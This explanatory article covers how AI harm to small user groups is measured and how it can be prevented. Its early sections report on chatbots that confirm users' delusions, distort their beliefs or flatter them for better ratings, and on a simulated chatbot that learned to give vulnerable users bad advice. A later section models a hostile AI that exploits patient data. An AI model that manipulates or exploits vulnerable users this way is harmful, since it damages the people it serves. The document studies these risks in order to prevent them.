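Such rare conditions are also difficult to count. Suppose 700 people in a million have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 999 wrongly, so only about 39 percent of the flagged users will have these signs. OpenAI warns that its figures include some false positives and may change as its methods improve. A detector may also miss people who never mention their distress to ChatGPT.

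The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any large population have mental health problems. Some users may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and it may help them.

Because these problems are rare, an A/B test also needs many users to detect an increase in them. Suppose a new version doubled the share of users with a serious problem from 0.07 to 0.14 percent. A test with about 34,000 users on each version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, if the company measured it. If the new version raised the share by only a tenth, to 0.077 percent, the test would need about 2.4 million users on each version. Among 800 million users, that smaller increase would still mean 56,000 more people with the problem each week.

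### OpenAI's later safeguards

OpenAI published these estimates when it announced a version of GPT-5 trained with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The experts found that in difficult conversations, it gave 39 percent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52 percent fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance.

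In everyday use, OpenAI estimated that inadequate responses had fallen by 65 percent for mental health and suicide and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance, compared with an earlier version of GPT-5. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change, so it is unclear how many users still receive bad responses. The experts also agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

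In May 2026, OpenAI described further work on risks that become clear only over time, such as when signs of danger are spread across several messages. It tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognize these risks. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the safeguard doesn't annoy most people, but it also shows that an overall preference test is a poor way to judge a feature that matters greatly to very few users.

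### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has studied harmful patterns in real conversations more directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using an automated system that lets researchers study patterns without reading individual conversations. The system looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation usually cannot show whether the user was harmed.

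Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. In a severe case of distorted belief, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about government surveillance. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

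Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users. These are counts of conversations, which may be spread among many people or concentrated among a few. If every user had ten conversations a week and the risk were equal in each, about 0.76 percent of users would have at least one severe case in a week. If the severe cases were instead concentrated among people whose every conversation was severe, only 0.076 percent of users would be affected, but each would have ten severe cases a week.

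Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to another, so they could not tell which pattern was more accurate. The risk they found was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up about 40 percent of all conversations, so an overall average makes the risk look much smaller than it is for people seeking personal advice.

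The risk also rose with users' vulnerability, emotional attachment and dependence on the chatbot. These characteristics may not have caused the increase, because people in difficult situations may also ask different questions. Still, grouping conversations by these characteristics is more useful to developers than grouping them by age or sex alone, and it suggests which conversations to check first.

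The estimates depend on the accuracy of the automated ratings. In more than 95 percent of the cases checked by people, the automated rating was within one level of the human rating. The scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so this is not a very strict standard. Mistaking even a small share of moderate cases for severe ones could noticeably change such low rates.

In about 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low because many people would never return to report what happened. However, errors in the automated ratings could make them too high.

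### Ratings from users at risk

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than the average conversation. Real users therefore sometimes reward answers that could harm them, as Williams and colleagues had assumed.

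Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had already acted against their values or adopted someone else's. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Asking for ratings later may therefore reveal some harms and miss others.

These comparisons do not show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the rise may be partly due to changes in who used Claude, who gave ratings or what people felt comfortable discussing.

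In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a newer reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would favour disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 answers to each, and selected those the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for a high score did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

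This is somewhat reassuring, because the reward model did not strongly favor disempowering answers from Claude the way raw user ratings might, though it did not discourage them either. The experiment selected among responses from a finished model, so it does not show what would happen over many rounds of training or whether a model would learn to treat vulnerable users differently.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

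On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks, and want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages.

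These are allegations, and individual cases cannot show how common such harm is. Establishing that training on users' ratings caused an injury would also require evidence of how the model would have behaved without those ratings.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, as reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system is perfect and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, but the states doubt that ChatGPT is now any safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections for teenagers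 did not work as intended.

Florida had filed the first state lawsuit on 1 June, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The complaint cites OpenAI's April 2025 admission about GPT-4o, PPC Land reports. OpenAI says it also faces dozens of private lawsuits, and that a court has combined some of those about mental health into a single proceeding in California.

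## Training methods that protect groups, and what they cost

Developers can try to prevent harm to subgroups by changing what they train a model to achieve. Suppose a company can choose among three new versions of its assistant. Group A makes up 90 percent of users and group B the other 10 percent. The table shows how each version would change each group's average score.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Mean change |
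|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +2 | −5 | +1.3 |
| Model 2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.95 |
| Model 3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.62 |

If the company maximizes the mean, it chooses model 1. If it first rules out any model that makes a group worse off, it chooses model 2, which has the higher mean of the two that remain. If it maximizes the smallest gain of any group, it chooses model 3, where the smallest gain is 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 in model 2.

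Replacing model 1 with model 2 lowers the mean by 0.35 points and spares group B a loss of 5 points. Replacing model 2 with model 3 lowers the mean by almost as much, but group B gains only 0.3 points. Among 1,000 users, group B would gain 30 points in total and group A would lose 360. This second change is hard to justify unless group B was much worse off to begin with.

The company could avoid the dilemma by giving model 1 to group A and model 3 to group B, which would raise the mean by 1.88 points. A hospital can similarly use the best available model for each group of patients. The methods below are mainly for cases where one model must serve everyone, often because the system cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

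### Training for the worst-off group

The best-known worst-group method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, a numerical measure of its errors. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group with the highest one:

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight q_g and repeat three steps:

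1. Take a training example from group g and calculate its loss, ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η·ℓ), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce ℓ, taking a larger step if q_g is larger.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the second group has 60 percent of the weight. After five updates for each, it has 88 percent if the losses have not changed. The weights stop moving when the losses are equal. Developers need to know each person's group during training, but not when they use the finished model.

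Group DRO often failed at first. One test used 162,770 photos of celebrities, and the model had to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 photos showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. On new photos, ordinary training and group DRO both classified only 41.1 percent of the worst group correctly. The networks were large enough to memorize the training photos, so every group's training loss fell close to zero. Group DRO then had no high-loss group to prioritize.

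Sagawa and colleagues solved this by making memorization harder, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameters. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size, because models usually do worse on new members of small groups than on the members they trained on. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,600. The next table compares the tuned methods on new data. Each cell gives the accuracy for everyone, then for the worst group.

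| Task | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO improved results for the worst-performing group in all three tasks and took less than 5 percent more computing time. Giving each group equal weight is simpler and worked nearly as well on the photos, but it did worse than ordinary training on the sentences.

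This improvement came with more errors for the majority. Suppose blond men were the worst group throughout and were as rare in the test photos as in the training photos. Group DRO would make three or four fewer errors on blond men and about 23 more on everyone else for every 1,000 photos. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms each person.

Group DRO also does not guarantee that no group is harmed, because it compares groups' results with each other and not with a baseline. Suppose group A scored 50 with the old assistant and group B scored 60. Model 1 would change these scores to 52 and 55, and model 2 to 51 and 60.5. Group DRO would favour model 1 because its lowest score is higher, even though it lowers group B's score by 5 points. To prevent subgroup harm, developers need to apply the objective to each group's change from the baseline.

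### Protecting groups that nobody recorded

A speech recognizer may work badly for people with a certain accent although the company has never asked anyone about their accent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a version of robust training for such cases. It considers every way of giving some users more weight and others less, up to a limit, and minimizes the average loss under the worst one:

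minimize over θ: max E_Q[ℓ], over all Q with E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] ≤ r

P is the users as they are, Q is the reweighted users, and Q/P is the number of times each user counts. To protect any group that makes up at least a share α of users, Hashimoto and colleagues limit the distance between P and Q to r = (1/α − 1)². For a group of 10 percent, r is 81, which is more cautious than necessary. Counting each member of that group ten times and ignoring everyone else gives a distance of 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9, so a limit of 9 would cover the group.

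Developers choose a threshold, η, and minimize the average of max(0, ℓ − η)², where ℓ is a user's loss. Users with a loss below η add nothing to this average, and large losses count for much more than small ones. Suppose nine users have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. In ordinary training, the tenth user accounts for 25 percent of the total. With η = 0.5, that share rises to 74 percent (2.5² out of 2.5² + 9 × 0.5²). Developers can repeat the training with different thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest limit on the worst-case loss.

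The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in Standard American English and African American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help. For African American English, the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect, so the workers only stood in for its actual users, and they simulated the effects over time.

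Those effects could be large, because a group's size depends on how many of its members stay. If 150 new members join each month and 70 percent of existing members stay, the group settles at 150/0.3 = 500 people. If 85 percent stay, it settles at 1,000. A larger group also contributes more training data. With ordinary training, a group can instead shrink. In another simulation, two groups started out equal, but random differences grew until one had almost vanished after 500 rounds. With robust training, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80 percent.

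The method cannot distinguish a neglected minority from bad data, because mislabelled examples, spam and deliberate attacks also produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that most need protection. Loss also did not match satisfaction in the autocomplete test. Workers typing the minority dialect ended up more satisfied than the others, apparently because they valued completed slang more than completed common words.

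### Setting a limit on harm

A no-harm constraint asks for less than a worst-group objective. The company maximizes the mean, but no group may lose more than a tolerance, ε:

maximize the mean change, subject to Δ_g ≥ −ε for every group g

where Δ_g is the group's average change from the baseline. A standard way to train with such a constraint is to give each group a Lagrange multiplier, λ_g, which works as a price on harming it. The developers alternate between two steps:

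1. Adjust the model to increase the mean change + Σ λ_g · (Δ_g + ε).
2. Replace λ_g with max(0, λ_g − s · (Δ_g + ε)), where s is a step size.

A group's penalty weight, λ, rises while the group is losing more than the tolerance, ε, and falls otherwise. If ε is 0 and only group B is at risk, the three models score 1.3 − 5λ, 0.95 + 0.5λ and 0.62 + 0.8λ. Model 2 has the highest score for any λ between about 0.064 and 1.1, so even a small penalty for harming group B rules out model 1.

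The loop can still end on the harmful model, even when it satisfies the constraint on average. With s = 0.02, λ starts at 0 and the loop selects model 1. Group B loses 5 points, so λ rises to 0.1 and the loop switches to model 2. Group B now gains 0.5 points, so λ falls by 0.01 a round until it drops below 0.064 and the loop switches back to model 1. The loop soon settles into one round of model 1 for every ten rounds of model 2. Group B's average change over those rounds is exactly zero, but a developer who stopped after a round of model 1 would release the model that harms group B. Real training changes a model more gradually, but developers should still check the version they intend to release, preferably on new data.

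Minimizing the gap between groups can harm both of them. Suppose a fourth model lowers both groups' scores by 1 point. A company that minimized the gap between the groups' changes would choose this model, because the gap is zero. A no-harm constraint prevents this levelling down, and a worst-group objective ranks the fourth model below models 2 and 3. But a worst-group objective scores a model that changes the groups by +0.6 and +0.8 the same as one that changes them by +0.6 and +5. Developers can use the mean to break such ties, which favors the second model.

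### Counting harm more heavily than benefit

Another option is to permit harm but give it extra weight. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, do this for individual harm. If harming one patient is w times as bad as helping one is good, and treatment itself costs nothing, the value of treating patients with profile x is

τ(x) − (w − 1) · h(x)

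where τ(x) is the average effect and h(x) is the share of patients whom the treatment harms. The researchers bound h(x) in the same way as Kallus, so they have to decide how to act when they know only a range.

Suppose 20 percent of patients with some profile survive without a treatment and 35 percent survive with it. The average effect is 15 points, but the treatment may harm between 0 and 20 percent of these patients. If w, the weight on harm, is 2, the value of treating them is between −5 and +15 points. Two doctors who agree on these numbers can still make different decisions. A doctor who compares the worst case with never treating anyone would withhold the treatment, because it might do net harm. A doctor who minimizes the largest possible regret would give it, because treating them wrongly would lose at most 5 points, while withholding treatment wrongly could lose 15.

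Ben-Michael and colleagues turn each rule into a score they can estimate from data, then search for the simple policy with the best total. They applied this to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Among 5,735 intensive care patients, they estimated that the procedure raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points. The policies were decision trees that use up to three yes-or-no questions about a patient.

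With equal weights on harm and benefit, the resulting tree might harm up to 6 percent of all patients and deny a useful procedure to more than 18 percent. Using it on almost nobody would avoid nearly all harm from the procedure but might deny up to 25 percent of patients a procedure that would help them, while using it on almost everybody might harm up to 30 percent. Weighting harm heavily produced a policy that rarely used the procedure and had higher expected mortality than the equal-weight policy. Dawid and Senn had objected to this kind of result. Because nobody had assigned the procedure at random, the estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival.

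Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a developer can get the same policies by minimizing missed benefits while capping the share of people harmed and the share treated. The Lagrange multiplier on the harm cap then acts as the extra weight on harm. A cap may be easier to discuss in public than a weight, but checking that a policy meets it still requires an assumption about how many people the treatment harms.

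### Language models for users who disagree

Reward models trained on pooled choices can completely fail to reflect a minority's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, varied the sizes of the groups, and tested how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
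|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With ten majority users for every minority user, the model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss. Yet its accuracy over all users, in the last column, was about the same as with groups of equal size, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

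Their remedy has two stages. The first learns a separate reward model for each group without knowing who belongs to it. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the language model, π, with the objective

maximize over π: min_u E[r_u] − β · KL(π, π₀)

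where r_u is the reward for group u and the last term penalizes drifting away from the original model, π₀. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it.

The researchers used MaxMin-RLHF to train Tulu2-7B, a small language model, on three datasets. GPT-4 compared its answers with the original model's from each group's point of view. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-4 preferred the new answers 56.6 percent of the time when judging for the majority and 57.2 percent when judging for the minority. With a single reward model and a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, the figures were 55.0 percent for the majority and 45.4 percent for the minority, so ordinary training left the minority worse off than the original model did. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, but the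 minority did better with MaxMin-RLHF in all three datasets.

Surprisingly, the majority lost nothing, perhaps because the two groups' wishes were easy to combine. In an earlier test with GPT-2, four-fifths of users wanted positive film reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones, and the model learned to write reviews that were both. When wishes conflict, some users have to lose out. In the dieting example, MaxMin training would give everyone the cautious advice, and nine in ten users would each lose 1 point. The groups were also easy to find in these experiments. The 60 training users came in two equal groups with clearly different tastes, and the algorithm sorted them correctly after four rounds. This is little evidence that it could find the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable to bad advice.

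Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult because people's choices reveal only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in one group leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it could make the other group look worst off in every round. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring each group's reward relative to its reward for the original model's answers, although a point of reward may still mean more to one group than to another.

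Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, leave out the reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's choices. The loss for one choice is

ℓ = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, π equals π₀ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.15. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the average loss of the worst group, using weights that grow with each group's accumulated losses, much as in group DRO. They draw examples in proportion to group size and then divide by each group's share, so that a small group does not lose influence.

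The method also adds the user's group to the prompt, which lets the model answer each group differently. A model that could do this perfectly would face no conflict between groups, so the extra weight mainly helps groups that have little data or are harder to learn. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps between groups on data about the opinions of different groups around the world.

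A group's loss can stay high even when the model serves it as well as possible. If the group's members choose almost at random, no model can bring their loss much below 0.69. Worst-group training will keep adding weight to that group without helping it, which leaves less weight for groups it could help. Developers could instead compare each group's loss with that of a model trained for that group alone. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group training may be too cautious and may lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between optimizing for the worst-off group and for the average.

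*MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin-RLHF to the common practice of maximizing a weighted sum of rewards. An opponent who chose the weights after seeing the model would put all the weight on the lowest reward, so the model that does best against this opponent is the MaxMin one. *MPO* proposes mixing models already trained for different preferences instead of training a new one. The method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings protects every listed group, not only the worst-off one.

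### Noise in small groups

A limit on harm is only as reliable as the measurement of that harm. Suppose a trial includes 100 members of group B on each version of the assistant, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the estimated effect is 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points. The trial would almost certainly detect the harm from model 1, which lowers group B's average score by 5 points. But model 2 would appear to harm the group about 36 percent of the time, even though it raises the group's average score by 0.5 points.

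Proving that a model is harmless takes far more people than detecting a large harm. The company would need about 4,900 members of group B on each version to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that model 2 does not lower the group's score at all. If it accepted a loss of up to 1 point, it would need about 550. A small tolerance can therefore make a constraint much more practical, as long as a loss of that size is acceptable.

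Worst-group training is even more sensitive to noise when there are many groups. If 20 groups all gained 1 point and each estimate had a standard error of 1.4, the group with the lowest estimate would appear to lose about 1.6 points on average. Training would then give extra weight to a group that needed no help. Repeating the measurement on new people would usually expose the error, because a different group would come last.

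### When the measured outcome is wrong

None of these methods can correct a bad choice of outcome, and some make the damage worse. One example is the chatbot discussed earlier, whose vulnerable users rated bad advice higher than good advice.

| Policy | Most users' rating | Vulnerable users' rating | Mean | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 | 4 |
| Bad advice for vulnerable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | 8 |

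Targeting vulnerable users barely raises the mean, but it doubles the lowest group's rating. A developer who adopted a worst-group objective to protect these users would therefore give the chatbot a much stronger incentive to harm them. A no-harm constraint on ratings would not prevent this targeting, because no group's rating falls. Williams and colleagues found that filtering out harmful conversations leaves the incentive in place. A constraint can help only if it uses a separate measure of harm, such as how often independent reviewers consider the advice given to vulnerable users dangerous.

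### Withholding data from an AI with uncertain aims

Giving an AI system more information about people can be dangerous if the system may be pursuing the wrong goal. Manski proved that an additional characteristic never lowers the value of the best policy, but his proof assumes a decision-maker who wants what is best for patients. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) drops that assumption. It models an institution that lets an AI decide whom to treat without knowing whether the AI shares its aims. In the model, a successful treatment is worth +1, a failed one −1, and no treatment 0.

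As safeguards, the institution can fix how many people in each group the AI treats and limit how much the AI's data reveal about who will benefit. It judges each arrangement by a weighted average of the best case, in which the AI is helpful and the data are as useful as they could be, and the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and uses the data to do damage.

In one example, treatment would succeed for four-ninths of a group, and the institution puts five-eighths of the weight on the worst case. The table applies this example to 900 patients. With restricted data, the AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but it cannot identify any type of patient whose chance of success is below one-third.

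| Arrangement | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with unrestricted data | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI with restricted data | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

A hostile AI with unrestricted data could fill all 400 places with patients whose treatment will fail. If its data is restricted, at least 50 of the 150 treatments must succeed, so the worst result is 50 successes and 100 failures. Fudenberg and Liang prove that limiting only the number of treatments leaves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss at one to one. Limiting the data raises that ratio, in this case to three to one.

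The best restriction applies to only one kind of data. If most people in a group would not benefit from treatment, the AI should be free to use data that identify those who clearly would, but it may need to do without data that identify those whom treatment would clearly harm. If most people would benefit, the reverse holds. The model can also help decide which groups to use AI for. In an example with three age groups, treatment succeeds for 44 percent of people aged 18 to 39, 70 percent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 percent of those over 75. As the institution becomes more cautious, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last. The right default is least clear for the youngest, so they stand to gain the most from good targeting relative to the risk.

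This is a useful correction to the idea that more data always help, but it would be hard to apply. The same blood test may identify both the patients who will benefit and those who will not. The institution also has to know the most that a capable AI could infer from scans or medical notes, even though in the model the institution does not understand how those data relate to the outcome. The AI in the model is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile, whereas a chatbot trained on ratings serves most users well and a few badly.

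Withholding profiles from the simulated chatbot would have made vulnerable users harder to target, but the chatbot also learned to recognize some of them from their replies. A well-behaved chatbot needs information about a user's eating disorder to avoid giving dangerous dieting advice. Withholding data therefore makes most sense when developers have a specific reason to distrust a system's goal and the data would help it exploit people more than serve them.

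### From choosing the outcome to monitoring after release

The order in which developers take these precautions matters, because a mistake in the outcome or the baseline undermines everything that follows.

1. Choose an outcome that reflects what people need, and compare it with a measure that will play no part in training, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the care-management algorithm.
2. Decide what the baseline is and how large a loss would be acceptable for each group, before seeing any results.
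3. List the groups that the system could plausibly harm, including rare ones, and record who belongs to them in the test data. This is worth doing even if the model itself will not use the information.
4. Train an ordinary model and compare each group's results with the baseline. If no group loses, a protective objective may cost the majority something for little benefit.
5. If a group does lose, try collecting more data from it or giving it a different model. If one model has to serve everyone, add a no-harm constraint. Keep worst-group training for groups that already do badly and that a better model could help.
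6. Test the exact version intended for release in a randomized trial with new people, and recruit extra members of the smallest groups. Use the acceptable loss from step 2 to calculate how many.
7. Release the new version gradually and keep a random share of users on the old one for a while. With a million users, 5 percent of them on the old version and a group that makes up a tenth of the total, the company would detect a half-point loss in that group more than nine times out of ten.
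8. Agree beforehand on the result that would trigger a return to the old version. Search the new data for harmed groups that were not on the list, confirm any finding on other users, and repeat the checks whenever the model, its users or its training data change.
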